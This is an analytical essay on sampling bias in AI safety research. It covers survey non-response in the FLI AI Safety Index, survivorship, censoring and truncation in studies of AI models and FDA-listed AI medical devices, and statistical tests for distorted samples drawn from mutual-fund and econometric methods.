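Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Anthropic still ranked first in that edition and Google DeepMind third, though neither had answered. The companies that answered had an average score of 1.32, slightly below the 1.46 average of those that didn't. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did answer for the winter 2025 edition, also titled *AI Safety Index*, and the five companies that answered took the top five places.

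| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (silent) | 2.67 (answered) | 2.66 (answered) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (answered) | 2.31 (answered) | 2.28 (answered) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (silent) | 2.08 (answered) | 2.01 (answered) |
| Meta | 1.06 (silent) | 1.10 (silent) | 1.32 (answered) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (answered) | 1.12 (answered) | 0.88 (answered) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (silent) | 0.87 (silent) |
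| xAI | 1.23 (answered) | 1.17 (answered) | 0.65 (silent) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (silent) | 1.02 (silent) | 0.47 (silent) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (silent) |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind started to answer, and their scores rose by an average of 0.18 in winter 2025. The scores of the five companies that hadn't changed their behaviour rose by an average of 0.27. If answering raises a company's score, these two companies should have gained more than the other five.

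The next edition fits better with the idea that answering the survey raises a company's score. Meta started to answer and gained 0.22, xAI stopped and lost 0.52, and the six companies that didn't change whether they answered lost 0.17 on average. Two of xAI's biggest falls were in governance and information sharing, where the survey should matter most. But DeepSeek, which has never answered, fell by just as much in both areas. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework in the meantime, which may explain some of its gain. Companies changed whether they answered only four times across two editions, and some of the indicators and the panel changed too, so the effect of answering could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

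### Rival explanations

Companies with good safety practices have more to gain from describing them, so they may be more likely to answer. Answering may also raise grades by giving reviewers more evidence. A third factor, such as a large policy staff, may make a company more likely both to answer and to score well.

A company's opinion of the institute could have the same effect. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers have similar concerns. A company whose leaders dismiss those risks may ignore the survey and also receive low grades for its plans to manage them.

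Some companies answer one request for information and ignore another, so they can't be sorted simply into open and secretive ones. Z.ai answered all three of the institute's surveys shown in the table but didn't reply to Wan and colleagues. Meta wrote a transparency report in 2025 but ignored both of the institute's surveys that year. Anthropic wrote no transparency report but answered the institute's survey in the second half of the year.

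The institute could measure how survey answers affect grades by giving some reviewers all the evidence except those answers. This would not be difficult, because it already highlights the answers in the material it sends to reviewers. Wan and colleagues could use public documents to score the seven companies that volunteered before reading the companies' reports. Either test would show how much taking part raises a company's score, but not whether the companies that take part are safer.

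To find out why silent companies score low, researchers need information about them that doesn't depend on their consent. Legal disclosures would help. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they have signed the voluntary code that accompanies the law. If such disclosures showed that silent companies had the same practices as the others, their low scores would mostly reflect a reluctance to share information.

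Persuading non-respondents to answer is hard even when they are individuals. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) surveyed AI experts about when advanced machine intelligence would arrive. The researchers worried that sceptics were refusing to answer, and one conference speaker did refuse because he considered the questionnaire biased. They chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three replied. Those three did not expect advanced AI to arrive especially late, but their answers are weak evidence of what the other 25 expected.

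### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 edition, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Businesses that use such a model can add the safety controls they need, and Mistral argues that independent scrutiny of open models guards against a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

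This claim has some merit. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the model is on other people's computers. Openness may also help explain the link between answering and scores, because three of the four companies that didn't answer in 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) are known for open-weight models.

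But openness doesn't account for all of Mistral's low grades. The company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not published the safety framework they call for. Wan and colleagues also gave it 18 in the transparency index, where they assessed a Mistral model that was not open-weight. Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 in the index, and the others averaged 35.

### Disclosure and harm

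Both indices are good evidence of what prominent developers disclose and say they do, but weaker evidence of what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documents. It also notes that reviewers' backgrounds influence their grades. Practice can also differ from policy. On whistleblowing, reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies.

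Neither index can establish whether safety practices reduce harm, because neither compares practices with later accidents across all developers. Checking whether companies with high grades have fewer incidents would not fill this gap, because the institute added major safety incidents to its indicators in 2026, so incidents now directly lower a company's grade. In the transparency index and the AI Agent Index, disclosing an incident can instead make a company look more open. A fair test would have to record practices before the accidents and include both the ten developers that Wan and colleagues left unscored and those that they excluded for not releasing a model.

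## What happens when systems are sampled by age?

Even if every developer were sampled and answered every question, a researcher would still be comparing old systems with new ones, which have had less time at risk and have usually undergone different tests.

### New systems have had little time to fail

Right censoring means that a study ends before some of its systems have failed, so the researcher knows only that those systems lasted until the study ended. Suppose that 10% of the AI systems in use fail seriously each year, whether or not their developers tested them. A hundred untested systems came out three years ago, and a hundred tested ones came out six months ago. By now about 27 of the untested systems and five of the tested ones will have failed. Testing would seem to prevent about four fifths of failures, even though it has no effect in this example and the untested systems have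 simply been in use longer.

Dividing failures by years of use fixes this example, because both groups have about one failure per ten years of use. It works less well if systems fail mostly when they are new, because the later years, with fewer failures, then make old systems look safer. Medical researchers often use the Kaplan–Meier method instead. Applied to AI systems, it calculates the share of systems still under observation that fail at each age.

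Suppose that 50 systems came out two years ago and 50 came out one year ago. Five from each batch fail in their first year, and nine of the remaining 45 older systems fail in their second. The chance of lasting two years is 90% × 80%, or 72%, so 28% of systems fail within two years. Dividing the 19 failures by 100 systems gives only 19%, because half of the systems have not had a second year yet. The 28% estimate depends on the newer systems failing as often in their second year as the older ones did, which is doubtful when developers change their designs every few months.

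Data on AI medical devices appear to show right censoring. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. In November 2024 they searched the agency's database for adverse events, which are reported malfunctions, injuries or deaths. They found adverse events for 7.1% of the devices cleared before 2021 and 2.0% of those cleared later. The newer devices may be safer, but they had also been on the market for less than four years.

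The same data show how age could distort an evaluation of a safety practice. Public summaries reported a safety assessment for 36.8% of the older devices and 13.4% of the newer ones. Even if these assessments made no difference to adverse events within either age group, pooling the groups would give adverse events for 6.2% of the devices with an assessment and 4.8% of those without one. Assessments would look slightly harmful only because they were more common among devices that had been in use for longer.

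### Old systems had to last

A study can also miss failures that happened before it began, because it includes only systems that lasted until then. This is called left truncation. Suppose two designs are equally safe. Each has 100 systems, of which 20 fail in their first year and leave the market, and 5% of the rest fail in their second. The old design was released in January 2025 and the new one in January 2026, and a researcher observes both during 2026. The researcher sees four failures among the 80 remaining old systems and 20 among the 100 new ones, so the old design looks four times as safe.

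Left truncation can also hide the benefit of a practice. Suppose testing catches faults that show up early. Of 200 tested systems, four fail in their first year and eight fail later. Of 200 untested systems, 16 fail in their first year and eight fail later. Testing has halved the failures, from 24 to 12. But a researcher who studies only systems that have already lasted a year finds that 4.1% of the tested systems and 4.3% of the untested ones fail, because the sample excludes the untested systems that failed early and that testing would have improved.

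### Adopters had to survive long enough to adopt

Developers often take up a safety practice some years after they start, which creates another problem. Suppose that 200 AI developers start at the same time and half of them close within two years. Of the remaining 100, 50 then hire an outside auditor, which has no effect. Over the next two years, half of the audited developers and half of the other 50 close.

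Suppose a researcher sorts all 200 developers by whether they ever had an audit. Of the 50 audited developers, 25 lasted four years, compared with 25 of the 150 unaudited ones, so audits seem to triple the chance of survival. But any developer that closed in the first two years would never have had an audit, so it counts as unaudited. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because no audited developer could have closed in that period. If serious accidents closed the developers, the researcher would also conclude that audits prevent accidents.

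Measuring survival from the two-year mark removes the bias here, since 25 of 50 developers then survive in each group. If developers adopt audits at different times, the researcher can count each developer as unaudited until its first audit and as audited from then on. Both methods require the date of adoption, which a survey of current practices provides only if it includes a question about it.

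### Models that nobody can query any more

AI developers retire models quickly, and outside researchers usually then lose access. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retirement. The seven retired models in the page's current status table lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 13, counting from the dates in their names. This median is subject to right censoring because it leaves out models that are still running.

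OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, 16 and 20 months after the dates in their names. Google's *Gemini deprecations* describes a model that has been shut down as "completely turned off". The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro lasted less than four months.

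If developers retire models only because of their age, researchers can no longer compare generations, but they can still compare models of the same age fairly. Anthropic says it retires old models because of the cost of keeping them running. However, OpenAI's notice periods don't apply when safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement, so it may retire models with known safety problems sooner than others.

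Suppose four of ten models from 2024 would fail a new safety test, but developers have since withdrawn three of those four. A researcher in 2026 can test only the remaining seven, and one of them fails (14%). If three of ten current models fail the same test (30%), models seem to have become less safe, although the true failure rate fell from 40% to 30%.

A retired model can also be replaced without the researcher noticing. According to Google's release notes, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. Someone who repeats an old test under the old name will get results from a different model, and may report that Gemini 2.5 Pro has changed. Google Cloud typically returns an error message for a retired model, which is better for research.

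A model's retirement date may also depend on whether a researcher studies the model itself or one product that uses it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed available to software developers until a shutdown due in January 2027. A study of ChatGPT would count it as retired almost a year earlier than a study of OpenAI's models would.

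A developer can keep a retired model without letting outsiders test it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed restricted research on past models among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic could therefore make old models available again, but outsiders can't use the stored weights in the meantime. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

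Preserving only some retired models can bias a sample. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to paying users, and to software developers on request. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found it compelling, and considered it its most aligned model when it came out in 2024. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. A researcher who used Opus 3 to represent the Claude models of its time would be testing the one that Anthropic thought behaved best.

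### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a better case for studying age because the FDA publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, with the date of each decision. Researchers can therefore count devices that have never been recalled as well as those that have. Almost all the listed devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require prospective testing on people.

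*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices on the list with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. These devices had 182 recall events, counting each recall of each device separately, and 79 of the events (43.4%) fell within 12 months of clearance.

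Lee and colleagues also used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of devices with no recall, which was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. So an estimated 8.2% of devices have a recall within five years. This is higher than the raw 6.3% because many devices on the list were less than five years old. The risk of a first recall falls with age, from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the next two and about 0.9% a year in the two after that.

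The 43.4% figure calls for more caution than the survival estimates. A few devices can dominate a count of recall events, as in the data of Lin and colleagues, where six devices had 67 of the 113 recalls. Young devices also inflate the share of recalls that happen early, because a ten-month-old device can't yet have had a late one. About a third of the 950 devices had probably been on the market for less than two years.

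Lee and colleagues note that 43.4% is about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Their comparison figure comes from a study of devices cleared between 2008 and 2017, and those devices probably had more time to accumulate late recalls. Age could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between AI devices and others.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). The analysis adjusted for both factors, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020.

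### Leaving out young devices or private companies

A researcher who began following each device on its first anniversary would miss 79 of the 182 recalls. From the survival estimates, they would calculate a first-recall risk of about 1.3% a year over the next four years. A hospital that used this figure for a newly authorised device would underestimate the device's first-year risk by more than half. If devices without clinical validation are especially likely to be recalled early, the researcher would also underestimate the benefit of validation, as in the example of testing and early faults. Lee and colleagues don't report the timing of recalls separately for validated and unvalidated devices, so the size of this effect is unknown.

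Choosing only devices authorised more than a year ago does not bias the results if the researcher looks up each device's whole history since authorisation. It helps, because every device has then had at least a full year in which it could have been recalled. Bias arises if the researcher starts observing devices some time after authorisation, or takes them from a catalogue that drops those with early recalls.

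Sampling only public companies would distort the results in a different way. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls, or about 33 recalls per 100 devices, compared with about three per 100 for private companies and 19 per 100 overall. A study of only public companies would include most of the recalls but overstate the number per device by more than 70%. It also couldn't show that recalls per device differed between public and private companies.

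Clinical validation was missing for 40% of the recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public companies. Private companies had only about 15 of the 182 recalls, so their figure is based on few cases.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster. Hardware is another possible explanation. Large scanner manufacturers are mostly public companies, and a scanner's mechanical parts can fail as well as its software. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty but not for whether a device included hardware. Larger makers may also detect and report more faults, as large AI developers do.

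### A second study with a smaller effect

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, 43 of which were recalled. It estimates a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur among devices of the same age that have not yet had one. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The two studies measured different things, so this result can't be compared directly with the odds ratio of 2.8, although it looks like much weaker evidence.

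| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any recall by November 2024 | Time from authorisation to recall, up to August 2024 |
| Devices compared | No reported validation against reported validation | No information about a clinical study against a reported study |
| Treatment of age | Cleared before 2020, or in 2020–2024 | Exact time since authorisation |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

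Ren and colleagues handle age better than Lee and colleagues, who treat a device cleared in January 2020 like one cleared in summer 2024, although the older one had over four more years in which it could be recalled. This could exaggerate the benefit of validation if validated devices tend to be newer. Lin and colleagues found that newer devices were more likely to come with reports of how well they worked. But they found no difference in recalls between older and newer devices, so the distortion may be small.

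The exposures differ because Ren and colleagues separated devices whose documents stated there was no clinical study from devices whose documents didn't mention one. The 1.39 applies only to the second group. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if its documents didn't mention one.

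Neither difference explains most of the gap between the results. In the raw data of Ren and colleagues, recalls affected 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 17 of the 218 without one and 13 of the 180 with no information. Combining the last two groups gives an odds ratio of 3.1, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues found. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are also usually similar when recalls are this rare. Most of the reduction from 3.1 to 1.39 therefore seems to come from the statistical model.

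The model includes more than 30 variables and pulls weak associations towards zero, which reduces the risk of false findings when there are only 43 recalled devices. One variable is hardware: recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, mechanical faults inflate the raw odds ratio for missing studies. This is a good reason to adjust for hardware and to suspect that 2.8 is too high.

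But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems people reported after authorisation. A device never tested in a clinic may confuse its users, and the problems they report may then lead to a recall. Adjusting for those reports would remove part of the effect under study, so 1.39 may be too low.

In any case, the interval from 0.84 to 3.52 is wide enough to include both no effect and the estimate of Lee and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. Ren and colleagues counted a variable as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio was above 1, which is a fairly lenient standard. They describe missing information as one of the most significant factors, but this result doesn't support so strong a claim.

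*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a tool that predicts recalls. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential variable in the tool. This agrees with Lee and colleagues but does not independently confirm their result, because the tool uses their dataset.

### Immortal time in the recall data

Clinical studies submitted for authorisation come before the device goes on sale, so they create no immortal time, but reports of problems do. Ren and colleagues recorded whether each device had ever had a given type of problem, without using the date of the report. Their model therefore treats a device with its first report in its fourth year as though it had had the problem since authorisation. The three years before the report, when the device had no recall, are counted as time with a reported problem, so the model underestimates the recall risk associated with reports.

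The opposite error is also possible, because some reports may follow a recall or be part of it. Ren and colleagues included field safety notices, which manufacturers issue in Europe to announce corrective action. Devices that had these notices but no adverse event reports in the US database had a hazard ratio of 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10). Some of the notices may announce the same decision as the US recall, in which case they could not have given advance warning of it. Using only the reports that came before each recall, and counting them from the day they appeared, would correct both errors.

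### A recall is a decision

A recall means that a maker decided to act, sometimes under pressure from a regulator. The device may stay in use, because a maker can carry out a recall by correcting software or a label. Recalls also vary in seriousness, and a simple count gives the same weight to two in the study by Lin and colleagues, one for missing precautionary statements and one for scanner noise loud enough to risk hearing loss.

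Recalls and reported harm overlap only partly. Lin and colleagues found 36 devices with adverse events, 14 of which had a recall. Another 26 devices had a recall but no reported adverse event. Most of the 489 adverse events were malfunctions, but 30 were injuries and one was a death. The database is known to miss many events. A maker that recalls a faulty device before it hurts anyone will look worse in a recall study than one that ignores the fault.

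### Do withdrawn devices stay on the list?

A recall alone does not seem to take a device off the FDA's list. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) compiled the data that Ren and colleagues later used. The downloaded FDA list included all 43 recalled devices. The paper classified the other 860 as available for clinical use, but a listed device that hasn't been recalled may no longer be on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the list as a resource for identifying authorised devices and gives no rule for removing discontinued ones.

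This makes the list much better than a catalogue of current products, because recalled devices remain in the denominator. The list still omits devices that were never authorised. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. Devices with very brief summaries may therefore be missing, and those could be the ones with the least clinical evidence.

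The FDA also adds devices to its list long after authorising them. The first version of the list went back to March 1997, according to *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, while the current one starts in September 1995. Late additions could cause left truncation if the FDA found surviving products more easily than discontinued ones. The effect is probably small, because authorisation documents remain available after a product is discontinued.

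The list's rapid growth makes right censoring a bigger concern. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries, 60.5% of them from January 2023 or later. If the FDA added 500 new devices to the 950 that Lee and colleagues studied, the share with a recall would immediately fall from 6.3% to 4.1%, even though no device had become safer.

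Each entry also represents an authorisation rather than a device. Alshahrani estimated that the 1,614 entries represent 1,195 different devices, because makers often seek a new clearance for a new version. This makes it harder to say how old a device is. Lee and colleagues' chart of recall times has a category labelled "Prior", apparently for recalls that began before the clearance date. This could happen if a recall of an earlier version was matched to a later clearance.

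Discontinued devices cause a less visible error. If a maker stops selling a device a year after authorisation and hospitals stop using it, no further recall is likely. But the device stays on the list, and a recall study without sales records will count every later year as time at risk. Recall rates for older devices will then look too low, and a researcher may conclude that the devices were safe in years when nobody was using them.

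## How can a researcher tell that a sample is distorted?

The FDA keeps recalled devices on its list, so researchers can count them. Most lists of AI developers drop companies that close, so researchers who use them have to look for indirect signs of what is missing. Every method of detecting these gaps requires either information from outside the sample or an assumption in its place.

### Rebuilding the original list

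The most direct check is to reconstruct the target population from records made while the companies still existed, such as funding announcements, incorporation records, old permit lists and archived product directories. The researcher picks a start date, lists every developer that appears in any of these records on that date, and marks the ones in the study. They then compare included and excluded developers on anything they can find out about both groups.

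Suppose 200 developers raised money in 2022 and a study covers 120 of them. Archived websites show that 48 of the 120 (40%) mentioned testing before release, compared with 16 of the other 80 (20%). The figure for all 200 is 32%, so the study's sample overstates how common the practice is by eight percentage points.

This shows that a rate is distorted, but not that the study is wrong about whether testing prevents accidents. That depends on the survival factor, which can't be estimated without accident records for the missing developers as well. Equal percentages would not have shown that the study was right either, since the excluded developers could test just as often and have far more accidents. Companies that never raised money, registered or applied for a permit still can't be found this way, and an archived website contains only what a company chose to publish.

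*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its sample therefore leaves out private companies, but incident databases include them, so a researcher can check who is missing. OpenAI, one of the missing companies, was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A researcher who used the sample to describe AI incidents in general would leave out one of the companies linked to the most incidents.

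### Mutual funds, where researchers have measured the bias

Mutual funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into other funds, so a database of current funds omits them. Finance researchers have been rebuilding lists that include them for decades.

Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, analysed mathematically how survivorship can make past performance seem to predict future performance. In their numerical examples, survivorship alone was strong enough to account for the evidence of predictability. A simpler example shows how this can happen even when every result is luck. Imagine 100 steady funds that gain or lose 1% each year and 100 volatile funds that gain or lose 10%. A coin toss decides each result, and any fund that loses 10% in either year closes. After two years, 25 volatile funds remain, all of which gained 10% twice. Among the survivors,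 the 75 funds that gained in the first year averaged a 3.3% gain in the second, while the 50 that lost in the first year averaged zero.

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) measured the bias by tracking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, the study calculated its return from the merger terms, which kept the fund in the data when it was most informative. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports that Elton, Gruber and Blake found survivorship raised measured performance by zero to two percentage points a year. He also cites estimates of 1.4 points from Malkiel, for funds that had lasted ten years, and 0.8 points from Brown and Goetzmann.

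A later paper with the same title explains some of this variation. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues found that the annual bias grew from 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples to one point in samples longer than 15 years. The evidence suggested that funds closed after several bad years rather than just one, which typically makes the bias grow with the length of the sample.

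They also found that studying only survivors weakened the evidence that performance persists, the opposite of its effect in the coin-toss example. If a fund closes only after a run of bad years, a survivor that started badly must have improved, so bad performance looks less persistent than it is. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the rule for survival. *j shape of performance persistence*, a response to the analysis by Brown and colleagues, adds that sorting funds into only two groups can hide signs of survivorship bias. A volatile fund that survived a terrible first year probably had a very good second one. If survivorship explains the link between first-year and second-year returns, second-year returns should be high for the worst first-year performers as well as for the best.

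Adding back the cases that dropped out can also introduce an error in the other direction. Suppose that every AI developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year and closes if it has one, and that a researcher follows all of them for two years. In the first year, 10% have an accident, which gives each of them a rate of one accident per year. Another 9% have an accident in the second year, which gives each of them a rate of one accident in two years. The average of all the developers' individual rates is 14.5% a year, because a developer that has an accident early closes before it can add accident-free years to its record. Dividing all the accidents by all the years of operation gives the correct 10%.

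Researchers cannot apply the mutual-fund figures to AI developers. The figures are percentage points of annual return, and they depend on how many funds closed, how badly those funds had done and how long the study lasted. Even within finance, subtracting the average bias from one fund's return makes sense only if all funds have the same expected return. Safety researchers usually want an odds ratio for accidents, and closures may distort the average without changing that ratio, as in Case A of the earlier example. Hedge funds are a closer parallel. They report their results voluntarily, as most AI developers do, and studies that used different databases found different survivorship biases (Liang, *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*).

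The design of starting from everyone who existed at a past date does carry over, but it is easy to neglect. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias. They recommend that each test include every company that existed at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange.

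### The transparency index with the same companies

When a study has two rounds, a researcher can recalculate any change using only the cases in both. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 57.93 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) put the fall in its headline, though it warned that the criteria had changed. The companies had changed too. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 14 developers, and Wan and colleagues scored 13, of which only nine were in both editions. Combining the figures in the two papers gives these averages:

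| Companies | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The same nine without IBM | 54.3 | 43.5 | −10.8 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 of the 17 points come from the change in which companies were included. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

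The other six points may partly reflect changes in the index and in which companies wrote their own reports, rather than falling transparency. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 36 were derived from old ones and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues also made some indicators stricter. Anthropic and Mistral had stopped writing their own reports, while the scores of companies that wrote them in both years hardly changed on average. That group is also selected, though, and its average depends heavily on IBM's gain of 31 points. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.

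The same check gives a very different result for the year before. The average rose by 21 points between the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the eight developers scored in both rose by 19, so the new companies explain little of the increase. But the researchers searched for public information in 2023 and asked developers for reports in 2024, and comparing the same developers doesn't correct for that change in method. According to Bommasani and colleagues, information that developers first released during the 2024 process accounted for 14.2 points on average.

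It can also be unclear what counts as the same developer. Hugging Face, one of the eight, appeared with BigScience in 2023 and with BigCode and ServiceNow in 2024, for a different model, and its score rose by 32 points. A fixed sample also excludes every developer that left between rounds. Researchers can use it to distinguish changes in which companies were included from changes within companies, but not to tell whether the companies that stayed are typical.

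### Did the developers that left already differ?

An attrition test compares the last records of cases that later disappeared with the records of those that stayed. In a crude test of this kind on the transparency index, the five developers that left after 2024 had averaged seven points more that year than the nine that stayed. The five included both the highest scorer, with 85, and the lowest, Adept, with 33. With scores this spread out and groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

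The econometricians Marno Verbeek and Theo Nijman proposed more formal tests in 1992, for studies that observe the same cases repeatedly. A researcher studying AI developers would regress accidents on the safety practice and add a variable for whether each developer is still in the study at the next round, or for how many rounds it stays. If the added variable predicts accidents after the regression accounts for other known differences, leaving the study is related to accidents.

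That isn't enough to show that the estimated effect of the practice is wrong. In Case A every developer that closed had had an accident, so this test would give a strongly positive result, yet the odds ratio among survivors was correct. Verbeek and Nijman's other approach, comparing the estimate from cases present in every round with the estimate from all available observations, is more useful here. If a researcher had recorded every accident before the closures, both odds ratios would be 0.26 in Case A. In Case B, the odds ratio would be 0.97 among survivors and 0.26 among all developers.

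Both tests depend on the survey recording an accident before the developer leaves the sample. If a company has an accident and closes between two annual surveys, its last record shows no accident, and the tests can miss the kind of exit that matters most. Developers that closed before the first survey are missing from both estimates, so the estimates can agree and both be wrong by the same amount.

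### The selection term in Heckman's model

Sometimes a researcher has a full list of developers but knows the outcome for only some of them. The economist James Heckman's selection model provides a test for this situation. The first step is to estimate each developer's chance of being in the sample, using facts known about all of them, such as size, age and funding. From that chance the researcher calculates a selection term:

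selection term = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, and z is the point at which Φ(z) equals the developer's chance of being in the sample. A developer with a 90% chance has a selection term of 0.20, and one with a 20% chance has a term of 1.40. The researcher then adds this term to the regression of the outcome on the practice. If the term's coefficient is further from zero than chance would explain, something the researcher hasn't recorded probably affects both who is in the sample and the outcome.

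This works well only if at least one of the facts affects inclusion without affecting the outcome, perhaps whether the researcher had a contact at the company. Without such a fact, the selection term is close to a linear combination of variables already in the regression, and the test will often miss a real problem. The model also assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, so a positive result can mean that this assumption is wrong. It suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as the cost of accidents, and needs modification for yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers who tried the procedure on mutual funds found that a poorly specified model could be a serious problem. Researchers can also use the model to correct for selection, with the same weaknesses.

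### Early and late replies

A survey researcher who has kept the dates of replies can compare developers that answered at once with those that needed reminders, on the assumption that reluctant respondents resemble developers that never answered.

In the earlier survey example, 24 of the 36 developers that replied tested thoroughly, although only 40 of all 100 did. Suppose that thorough testers made up 15 of the 20 that replied to the first email, six of the ten that replied after one reminder and three of the six that replied after two. The share falls from 75% to 60% to 50%, so a researcher could correctly infer that it is lower still among the 64 that never replied. But a researcher who assumed that those 64 were like the last group would estimate that 56% of all developers test thoroughly, which is closer to the true 40% than the survey's 67% but still much too high.

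A flat trend from early to late replies does not rule out distortion, because companies that refuse on principle may have little in common with those that are slow to reply. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies often had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing information, so a late reply may simply reflect a company's large size.

The 2025 transparency index shows a similar gradient. Companies that volunteered a report scored highest on average, followed by the two that responded only after seeing their draft scores, and then the other four. More open companies may engage sooner, but taking part also raises a company's score, so the same pattern could appear even if all the companies were equally open.

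### Outcomes that the practice can't affect

A negative control is an outcome that the practice being studied could not have changed. If the two are associated anyway, something else must be producing the association. For example, testing a model for dangerous behaviour should have no effect on how often its developer faces trademark lawsuits. If surviving developers that test have half as many of these lawsuits as surviving developers that don't, the researcher should doubt that testing explains their lower accident rate.

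A negative control has a true odds ratio of 1, so by the survival formula its odds ratio among survivors equals the survival factor for that outcome, provided there is no confounding. This equals the survival factor for accidents only if the control outcome and accidents affect survival in the same way. The best control is therefore an outcome that threatens a company about as much as a serious accident does, which trademark disputes rarely do.

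An easier control to find is an accident that happened before the developer adopted the practice. Uber's self-driving unit set up its safety department after the crash in Tempe, so an association between safety departments and earlier crashes would show that accidents were leading developers to create the departments. In the recall data on medical devices, mechanical recalls could serve as a control, because a study of how accurately a device diagnoses patients could hardly prevent its mechanical parts from breaking. If devices without clinical validation also have more mechanical recalls, part of their higher recall rate probably comes from having more hardware.

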